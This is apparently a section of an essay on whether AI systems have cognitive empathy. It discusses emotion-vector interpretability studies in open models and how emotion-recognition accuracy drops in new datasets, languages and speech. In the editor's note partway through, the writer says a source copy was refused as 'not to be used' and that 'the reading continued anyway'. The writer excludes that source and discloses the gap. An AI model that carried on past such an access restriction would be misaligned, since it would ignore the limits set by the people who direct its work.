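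The valence result held up well. It correlated with human ratings at 0.72 and remained stable when Hollowell used fewer feelings or other layers. For arousal the correlation was 0.67, almost the same as in Claude, but it appeared only in later layers and with all 171 feelings. When he used random sets of 27 feelings, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. He therefore does not count the arousal result as replicated.

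Other groups have had similar difficulty with arousal. Hollowell cites a study of three models in which a single dimension correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but none correlated with arousal at more than 0.54. In another study, the arousal correlation was about 0.2 for one collection of stories and above 0.4 for another. Many models thus seem to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings. This distinction would help a perceiver tell that Mara is not delighted, but not whether she is disappointed or ashamed.

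Hollowell also checked how much of the structure was present before the first layer. At that point, each word or piece of a word has the same list of numbers in every sentence. Vectors based on these lists already correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.48, but with ratings of arousal at only 0.18. Much of the pattern for valence therefore comes from the choice of words, even in stories that never name the feeling. The model's layers strengthen this pattern and account for most of the pattern for arousal.

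Hollowell had less success using the vectors to identify feelings in twelve short scenarios. The correct feeling never ranked first. Some vectors scored highly regardless of the text, and when he corrected for this, the correct feeling ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all twelve scenarios. He treats this result only as a clue, because he chose the correction after seeing the test fail. He had also measured the activity at the end of the user's message, while the Anthropic team had measured it at the start of the assistant's reply, where the signal was stronger. The failure is therefore weak evidence that Gemma lacks the information, but the vectors don't work as a simple readout of what someone feels.

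#### What activates the vectors

In a collection of 47,274 ordinary documents, a patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most strongly activated the vectors for both "desperate" and "surprised". For 52.6 per cent of the vectors, the strongest response was to a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". Many of the numbers were part of a code that replaced people's names. Random patterns responded most strongly to such items even more often, so the problem comes partly from looking at extreme responses.

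Closely related feelings were also hard to tell apart. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 most activating passages, which is reasonable for near-synonyms. But 16 vectors for different kinds of fear mostly responded to the same few descriptions of physical signs of alarm, such as a racing heart.

The vectors still carry information. All 171 responded more strongly to stories about the matching feeling than to ordinary text, and the passages that most strongly activated them often fit that feeling when Hollowell read beyond the single strongest word. But one high value isn't enough to show that the model has inferred a feeling. If the vector for "relieved" is active at some word in Mara's message, researchers need to find out what else activates it before concluding that the model has inferred her relief.

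Hollowell's study supports the claims about how models represent feelings, but it does not test the claims about how those representations affect behaviour, because he did not steer Gemma. The study is also not fully independent of Claude, which wrote the stories and, in a later version, checked many of his calculations.

### From appraisals to feelings

A model could have a pattern for every feeling without working out why anyone has it. Psychologists use "appraisal" to mean a person's judgement of what an event means for her, including whether it is pleasant and who is responsible for it. Guilt and sadness are both unpleasant, for example, but people feel guilty mainly about things they think they caused.

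Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for appraisals inside models. They used 6,800 descriptions of emotional events. The writers had reported which of 13 feelings they had and rated the event on 23 appraisals, so their own reports served as the ground truth.

The researchers asked ten models to name the writer's feeling in one word. They then analysed only the descriptions for which the model and the writer agreed, at least 2,700 for each model. This suits a study of how models reach right answers, but it leaves open whether the same process also produces wrong ones.

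#### Where the answer forms

Probes for the feeling became more accurate from layer to layer until about the middle of each model, then improved little. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the improvement slowed at layer 10 of 16.

The researchers then used activation patching. They took the model's activity on a description of one feeling, such as guilt, and copied it into the model's run on a description of another, such as sadness, at the last position before the answer. Copying from early layers had no effect, but copying from layer 10 or later usually made the model give the answer for the first description.

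Success in the final layers is unsurprising, because the activity there must already contain the word the model is about to print. A more informative result is that copying only the output of the attention units worked in layers 9 to 11 but not later. Attention brings in information from other words, and in layer 9 the model began to attend strongly to the emotionally important words in the description. The researchers suggest that the middle layers collect this information at the last position and that later steps turn it into an answer. All ten models showed a similar pattern. The final layers mattered most in a comparison task about grammar, so answers do not always form in the middle layers.

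#### Changing an appraisal

Tak and colleagues also trained probes for the appraisals and used the resulting patterns to steer Llama 3.2 1B. Strengthening the pattern for another person's responsibility made the model output "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model output "guilt" more often. Strengthening the pattern for pleasantness produced more answers of "joy" and "pride", while weakening it produced more answers of sadness, guilt and anger. Appraisal theory predicts these changes. They occurred when the researchers steered layer 9, but not much earlier or later layers.

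This is the most direct evidence here that a model might derive a feeling from what an event means to someone. If the same process applies to Mara, telling the model that the panel cheated should strengthen the pattern for another person's responsibility and so make "angry" more likely.

But the result has another possible explanation. In the same model, the patterns for appraisals partly overlapped with those for the associated feelings, so adding the pattern for another person's responsibility may have directly added some of the pattern for anger. The researchers separated each appraisal's pattern from those of the other appraisals, but not from those of the feelings. They acknowledge that appraisals and feelings might only be correlated inside the model, or that feelings might influence appraisals instead.

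A stronger experiment would start by changing the story rather than the model's activity. Researchers could add the sentence about the cheating panel, check that the responsibility pattern became stronger, and then cancel that increase. If the model's answer went back from "angry" to "disappointed" with the sentence still in the story, the answer would depend on the appraisal. If the answer stayed "angry", the model must have reached it another way.

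### The four requirements

The middle version of the mechanism-based account has four requirements. The table applies them to the open models in these three studies. It doesn't cover Claude, whose internal activity outsiders cannot examine.

| Requirement | Evidence from the open models | A useful further test |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the feeling | Partly supported | Messages with similar words but different or mixed feelings |
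| Assign it to the right person | Untested | Stories in which two people have opposite feelings |
| Derive it from that person's beliefs, aims and situation | Partly supported | Cancelling the effect of a new fact on an appraisal |
| Use the result in producing the answer | Supported for one-word answers | Replies and advice in longer conversations |

The models represent broad kinds of feeling, even when a story never names them. The evidence is only partial, because word choice explains much of the probes' success and closely related feelings tend to overlap. Each text also had a single label, so the studies cannot show whether a model represents Mara's disappointment and her small pleasure at the same time.

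None of the three studies tested whether a model connects each feeling with the right person. After Mara's story, a probe could find patterns for both disappointment and delight even if the model had confused her with her friend.

The appraisal experiments give some support to the third requirement, but only in one very small model. They also cover general judgements, such as pleasantness and responsibility, rather than what a particular person wanted or believed.

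The evidence for the fourth requirement is stronger. Activation patching changed the answers of all ten models, which shows that the copied activity helps produce those answers. Some of that activity may only prepare the model to print a particular word, but the effect of the attention units in the middle layers suggests that the activity does more than this. A model might still name Mara's feeling correctly and then fail to use it when giving her advice.

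### Whether predicting a character counts as simulation

Language models learn to predict what people write, including what characters in stories say and do. A model can continue Mara's message to her sister more accurately if it has some estimate of how Mara feels. People often say the model is simulating Mara, which is true in the sense that a weather program simulates a storm without producing rain.

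In the debate about empathy, simulation has a narrower meaning. The perceiver must reuse its own process and enter a state that resembles the target's. Predicting Mara's next sentence does not require simulation in this sense, because knowledge of how disappointed people write could be enough.

There is some evidence that models reuse part of what they have learned about characters. Hollowell describes work by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, who trained language models with rewards and looked for a pattern that tracked how well things were going for the model. The pattern they found closely matched the valence dimension of emotion vectors they extracted with the Anthropic team's method. It was already partly present in models that had only learned to predict text, so the later training seems to have used an existing pattern instead of creating a new one.

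If that is right, the same pattern helps a model represent both its own successes and the feelings of characters. This resembles the reuse that simulation requires, but in the opposite order. People are usually thought to have their own feelings first and then use them to understand others, whereas a language model would first learn about other people's feelings and later apply part of that knowledge to itself.

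The resemblance matters, though the order may not matter much. A shared dimension from good to bad is far less specific than disappointment at losing a job to a friend, and it could exist in a system that feels nothing. The evidence so far therefore fits theorising at least as well as simulation, and the middle version of the mechanism-based account is compatible with either.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use the Sofroniew page (S2). According to the researcher's note, a copy of this paper was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address, and the reading continued anyway. The section's account of that study comes from Hollowell, so it lacks the drug-dose test, the detailed steering results and the present-speaker and other-speaker findings you asked for, and the table covers only the open models. If you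 clear the paper, these should be added and the verdicts revisited.

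## Loss of accuracy in new settings

Researchers who cannot examine a system's internal activity can learn something about how it infers feelings by testing it in a new setting, with people, cultures, situations or kinds of input that differ from those its developers used to train or test it. If its accuracy falls, its errors may show what it was relying on.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems infer feelings from messages between colleagues. The literal reader uses only the emotional words in a message and takes them at face value. The situation reader infers what the writer wanted and what has happened to her. A researcher tests both on 100 messages, 80 of which have emotional words that match the writer's main feeling. The literal reader gets those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. The situation reader gets four in five right in both groups. Both systems therefore score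 80 per cent.

The company then announces that managers can read everyone's messages. People become more guarded, and their words now don't match their feelings in 60 out of 100 messages.

| | Words and feelings disagree in 20 of 100 | Words and feelings disagree in 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reader | 80 + 0 = 80 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| Situation reader | 64 + 16 = 80 | 32 + 48 = 80 |

If *d* is the proportion of messages in which words and feelings disagree, *a* is a system's accuracy when they agree, and *b* is its accuracy when they disagree, then its overall accuracy is (1 − *d*)*a* + *db*. This equals 1 − *d* for the literal reader and 0.8 for the situation reader, whatever the value of *d*. If one message in twenty were misleading, the literal reader would score 95 per cent, 15 points more than the situation reader. A test with few misleading messages would therefore favour the literal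 reader, even though it understands less.

Mara's "Congratulations, I mean it" is one of the misleading messages. The literal reader outputs "pleased", which describes only a small part of what she feels, and the situation reader will probably output "disappointed". The researcher could have told the systems apart in the original test by scoring the two kinds of message separately. A new setting is most useful when nobody has guessed in advance which cue a system relies on.

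### Speech and faces

Developers often train a speech or face system on one collection of recordings or photographs and test it on another. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's speech model Qwen2-Audio on actors reading set sentences. On a scale where 100 is perfect and rare feelings count as much as common ones, it scored 91.1 on other recordings from the same collection but 30.7 on dialogue from the television series *Friends*. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) tested three face systems in the same way, using three collections of photographs. The accuracy of one system, DAN, fell from 76 per cent to 37 per cent.

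These drops in accuracy exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity, because some collections are harder than others. A fairer comparison is with the score the same system gets on the new collection after training on it, shown in the last column of the table.

| System | Trained on | Then tested on | Score on the familiar collection | Score on the new collection | Score on the new collection after training on it |
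|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio (speech) | Actors' set sentences | *Friends* | 91.1 | 30.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio (speech) | *Friends* | Actors' conversations | 39.3 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| DAN (faces) | RAF-DB | ExpW | 76 | 37 | 60 |
| POSTER++ (faces) | RAF-DB | AffectNet | 92 | 49 | 67 |
| POSTER++ (faces) | AffectNet | RAF-DB | 67 | 75 | 92 |

Qwen2-Audio scored about 60 points lower on *Friends* than on set sentences, but about 52 of those points would have been lost even if it had been trained on *Friends*. Unfamiliarity therefore explains only about 9 points of the drop. For DAN, it explains 23 of the 39 points. In the last row, POSTER++ scored higher on the new photographs than on the familiar ones, but still 17 points below what it could have achieved on them. These estimates are rough because the speech collections use different lists of feelings, and Alibaba has not disclosed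 whether Qwen2-Audio had already processed some of the recordings.

Some systems did well in new settings. Qwen2-Audio did almost as well on the actors' conversations when trained on *Friends* as when trained on those conversations. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a model trained on Thai speech recognised feelings in German and Italian recordings better than a model trained on a well-known English collection. Other results were poor. In *SETEAB* (2026), the best of the four systems compared, a specialised speech system, had an average accuracy of 37.5 per cent across unfamiliar collections.

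*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, lists several reasons for the losses: differences in cameras, the people photographed, how strongly they express feelings and how annotators label them. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) reports that a network could learn to tell which collection a photograph came from, because the collections differ in features such as resolution, cropping and lighting. A system trained to recognise emotions could rely on such features instead of facial expressions. For example, if most of the blurred photographs in one collection showed sad people, the system could learn to answer "sad" whenever a photograph was blurred, which would improve its accuracy on that collection but cause errors elsewhere.

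The labels may also be wrong. Jamróz and colleagues point out that people collected these photographs from the internet and then labelled them, so nobody can be sure what the person in a picture felt. Some of the measured loss may occur only because two groups of annotators disagree.

#### The weak link between faces and feelings

A system that learned to label faces perfectly would still often be wrong about feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that angry people frequently don't scowl and that people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating hard. How people express a feeling also varies with culture and situation.

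Recital 44, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, raises similar concerns. It lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of systems that infer emotions, and notes that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It gives these shortcomings and the imbalance of power at work and in education as reasons to prohibit such systems in those settings, except for medical or safety purposes.

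The recital contains no figures, and its criticism does not automatically apply to language models. Recital 18, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, limits the term "emotion recognition system" to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. As EUobserver notes, the prohibition therefore does not cover chatbots that infer feelings from text. It would cover a system that read Mara's face at work, but not one that read only her message.

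### Other cultures and languages

Language models depend heavily on English and Western text, and *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) cites evidence that they rely on culturally biased assumptions when interpreting emotional situations. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving 17 models the same short scenarios in seven languages. At least five native speakers of each language chose a feeling for each scenario from a list of 14, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that language. One scene contains white lanterns, which many people in East Asia associate with funerals but people elsewhere may find peaceful or festive.

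On the scenarios without pictures, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 61.8 per cent right in English and 29.6 per cent in Japanese. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 53.7 per cent in English, 50.4 in Swahili and 43.0 in Japanese. The researchers had selected scenarios for which AI models gave different answers in different languages, so the gaps would probably be smaller in a random sample of everyday situations. The answers counted as correct were those most speakers of a language would expect, which may be wrong about a particular speaker.

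A model can score poorly in another language even when it has relevant knowledge of the culture. On the scenarios with pictures, Google's Gemma 3 matched 30.5 per cent of the Japanese answers when the researchers prompted it in Japanese, but 44.1 per cent when they prompted it in English. The model apparently had some relevant knowledge that it failed to use when working in Japanese.

*ArtECulture* (2026) suggests that missing knowledge is a more likely cause. It tested models on the feelings that images evoke in people from different cultures. Qwen3.6-27B was most accurate for the English-speaking culture, regardless of the prompt's language. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 0.74 points and lowered it for Arabic. Longer reasoning is of little use to a model that lacks the relevant cultural knowledge, such as what white lanterns are for.

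### Altered stories

Researchers can also keep the language and culture the same and change the story. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) used short stories about business deals and about a game in which players can split a prize or steal it. The researchers varied details such as how fairly someone was treated, and had language models rate the fairness. Every model's ratings changed in the expected direction. A system that only counted emotional words would have had trouble with this. However, recognizing unfairness is an early step towards inferring how the loser feels, and a model may still do the later steps poorly.

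*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) compares models' accuracy on the famous story from the Sally-Anne test with their accuracy on newly generated stories of the same length. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her toy where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. A model that had only learned this story would do worse on the new ones. The stories are about beliefs, but researchers could test inferences about feelings in the same way.

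Models have more trouble recognising feelings that people do not state. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at recognising feelings in general, but all were weak at recognising hidden ones. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, also describes strong results for stated feelings and persistent limits for implied ones. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) removed the emotion word from people's own accounts and had models fill it in. The models often chose a different word from the writer's.

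One would expect this pattern if models relied partly on explicit words, but also from any other perceiver, because a hidden feeling leaves less evidence. Showing that a model takes words too literally would require messages like Mara's, in which the situation gives enough information to correct the impression the words create.

### Words against voice

Moving from writing to speech changes both the evidence available to a model and the correct answer. Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026), in *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited*, first had eight language models rate how pleasant and how intense the feelings were in written descriptions of emotional situations. For the best model on each scale, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.97 for pleasantness and 0.93 for intensity. The researchers then had the models rate podcast transcripts and compared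 those ratings with the emotion in the recordings. The best correlations fell to 0.63 for pleasantness and 0.38 for intensity.

The models could read as well as before, but the transcripts left out the speaker's tone, which carries much of the information about intensity. A model that processed the sound reached a correlation of 0.77 for intensity on podcast recordings. Adding the surrounding text did not clearly help with audiobooks and TED talks, although the researchers had to use the sound model's own output as the correct answer in those tests. If Mara sounds close to tears when she says "Congratulations", a perceiver with only the transcript lacks evidence that a listener would have.

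Models that receive both the words and the sound can still neglect the sound. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings in which words and voice conveyed the same feeling with sarcastic remarks, in which they conflicted. Given both the recording and the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 14 percentage points higher than always choosing the most common answer would have when words and voice matched, but only about 4 points higher when they conflicted. Its accuracy was similar in both cases, at 40.2 and 42.6 per cent, but always choosing the most common answer would have scored 26.5 per cent on the matching recordings and 39.0 per cent on the sarcastic remarks, whose correct answers were less varied.

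The model did make some use of tone of voice. When actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with various feelings, it scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for always giving the most common answer. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it scored only 15.7 per cent.

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5, did much better. Jing and Laban (2026) tested it on acted speech in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. In its best condition, it correctly identified the emotion in 94.4 per cent of recordings in which words and voice agreed and 85.1 per cent of those in which they did not. By the formula given earlier, if disagreement rose from a fifth to three fifths of cases, its overall accuracy would fall from 92.5 to 88.8 per cent, a loss of 3.7 points compared with the literal reader's 40.

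The loss was also modest in Jing and Laban's main analysis, which covered three collections and controlled for the feelings expressed and the length of the recordings. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement between words and voice raised the odds of an error by 15 to 25 per cent. Jing and Laban note that people also find it hard to judge whether words and voice conflict, and often give more weight to the voice.

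### People lose accuracy too

People can read some people much better than others. In 1992 Linda Stinson and William Ickes used Ickes's video method to compare pairs of male friends with pairs of male strangers. The friends inferred each other's thoughts and feelings more accurately, apparently because they knew more about each other's lives. If Mara stops the recording at a moment when she was thinking about her parents, an old friend may know that they pressed her to apply for the job.

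Culture has a similar effect. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people judged emotional expressions from other cultures better than chance, but were more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. In later experiments, Elfenbein and Ambady found that people with more exposure to a culture were faster and more accurate at recognising emotions in its members' faces. Petri Laukka and Elfenbein reported in 2021 that people also recognise feelings better in voices from their own culture.

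Nobody concludes from this that people lack cognitive empathy. Someone who reads her friends well and foreigners less well still has cognitive empathy, though she has more of it for her friends. So a fall in accuracy cannot by itself show that a machine lacks cognitive empathy, unless the kind of fall justifies holding machines to a stricter standard.

### What a loss can show

A perceiver may do worse in a new setting because it never had the capacity to infer feelings. The literal reader, for example, succeeded in the original office because most people there were frank, and it already failed with everyone who was not.

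A system may have a real ability to infer feelings, but only in some settings. For example, it might work out what adults at work are feeling, even when they are guarded, but be unable to follow the shifting loyalties in a group of teenagers, however carefully someone explains them.

Finally, the system may lack information about the new setting. Suppose unsuccessful applicants in Mara's company get first choice of a better-paid post next month. A system that does not know this will overestimate her disappointment, just as a perceptive visitor would.

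Two tests can separate these explanations. The researcher first tests the perceiver in the familiar setting on cases where the obvious cue and the feeling disagree. She then gives the perceiver the relevant facts about the new setting and tests it there again, without further training.

| Explanation of the loss | Familiar setting, cue and feeling disagree | New setting | New setting with the facts supplied |
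|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capacity | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Capacity with a limited range | High accuracy | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Missing information | High accuracy | Low accuracy | High accuracy |

The facts must not reveal the answer. "Unsuccessful applicants get first choice of a better-paid post" is suitable because the perceiver still has to work out what this means for Mara, whereas "Unsuccessful applicants here are usually cheerful" states the feeling directly. The researcher should also include people to whom the fact makes no difference, such as an applicant who is leaving the company next week, to detect a system that has only replaced its old rule with a new one and now answers "hopeful" for everyone.

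A test is weaker if the system first receives labelled examples from the new setting. *M4SER* (2025) describes giving a speech system between 5 and 60 labelled recordings of each feeling from a new collection. Its accuracy on four feelings reached 75.9 per cent in the transfer from *Friends* to actors' conversations. This is useful to developers, but the literal reader could improve in the same way. With enough labelled messages from the guarded office, it could learn that "congratulations" goes with disappointment there, without considering what any writer wanted.

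When people become less accurate in a new setting, the reason often seems to be that they lack information. In a 1995 study by Carol Marangoni, Ickes and others, people watched recordings of psychotherapy clients and inferred their thoughts and feelings. They became more accurate as they saw more of each client, and those who were told what the client had actually been thinking improved faster. The podcast results also fit this explanation, since the transcripts lacked the speaker's tone. Gemma's results in Japanese are harder to explain this way, because changing the language of the prompt helped without adding any facts about Japan.

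Researchers cannot run the second test on most face systems. A network that accepts only a photograph cannot use the fact that Mara lost a job to a friend, even if it labels her expression correctly in every country. Language models can receive such facts, so researchers can test whether the models use them.

### How the two accounts treat a loss

A defender of the outcome-based account can respond to a loss of accuracy in the same way as to the generality problem, by naming in advance the people and situations her claim covers. She might include people who write frankly to colleagues in English and exclude guarded people and Japanese speakers. Atari, Seker and Zewail give a reason to welcome such limits, arguing against assuming one universal standard for empathic AI and recommending that we ask "Empathy for whom?"

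In the two-system example, someone who restricts the claim has to give the literal reader and the situation reader equal credit in the original office, because both score 80 per cent there. She could avoid this by also requiring good accuracy on misleading messages, which would exclude the literal reader. If she instead limits the literal reader's range to messages whose words match the feeling, the remaining ability is close to labelling.

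On the mechanism-based account, errors are evidence of how a perceiver works. The literal reader's errors all follow the words, so it probably was not considering anyone's situation. But different processes can produce the same errors. A thoughtful colleague who has just arrived from a very frank workplace may also take everyone's congratulations at face value, because he wrongly believes that people here say what they feel. If both are told that managers read the messages, only the colleague will begin to interpret them differently. A pattern of errors is therefore much stronger evidence when researchers also know what corrects it.

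### A combined view

These considerations suggest a view that combines parts of both accounts. A perceiver has cognitive empathy for a stated range of people and situations if its inferences about them are accurate enough, and accurate because its process tracks the target's situation. As in the middle version of the mechanism-based account, tracking the situation means that the inferences depend on what the target wants, what she believes and what has happened to her, not just on her wording.

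On this view, the situation reader has cognitive empathy for the colleagues and the literal reader does not, even in the office, where the two readers score equally. People still count as having cognitive empathy for their friends, although they read strangers less accurately. Simulation and theorising can both count as cognitive empathy, but simulation will usually cover a narrower range of people because it works less well with those unlike the perceiver.

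Someone who judges only by outcomes will object that how a system reaches its answers makes no difference to its users. If a shortcut correctly identifies the feelings of 95 per cent of a company's employees, its errors are spread evenly among them, and nothing about the company ever changes, a manager would lose nothing by relying on it.

The best reply to the manager is that nobody can promise a company will never change. The process matters because it affects how well a perceiver is likely to judge people and situations that no test has included. If someone could guarantee that the setting would stay the same, the manager would have no practical reason to care about the process. The disagreement would then be about what understanding is, and Block's machine gives some reason to think that accurate answers are not enough for it.

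The combined view also faces an objection about the range. Suppose a perceptive nurse moves to a country whose customs she doesn't know and misreads most of her patients on the first day. The combined view implies that she lacks cognitive empathy for them, although nothing in her mind has changed since she left home. A defender of the mechanism-based account could say that she still has cognitive empathy and only lacks information, just as people don't lose their sight in the dark.

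The comparison is partly right. The nurse still has the ability she used at home, but she does not yet understand how these patients feel, and it would be misleading to tell them that she does. She can still learn to understand unfamiliar patients. If a colleague explains that patients there seldom complain to staff about pain, she can use that fact the same afternoon with people she has never met. A system that needed thousands of labelled patients to make the same adjustment might eventually match her accuracy on that ward, but it would have to start again on the next one.
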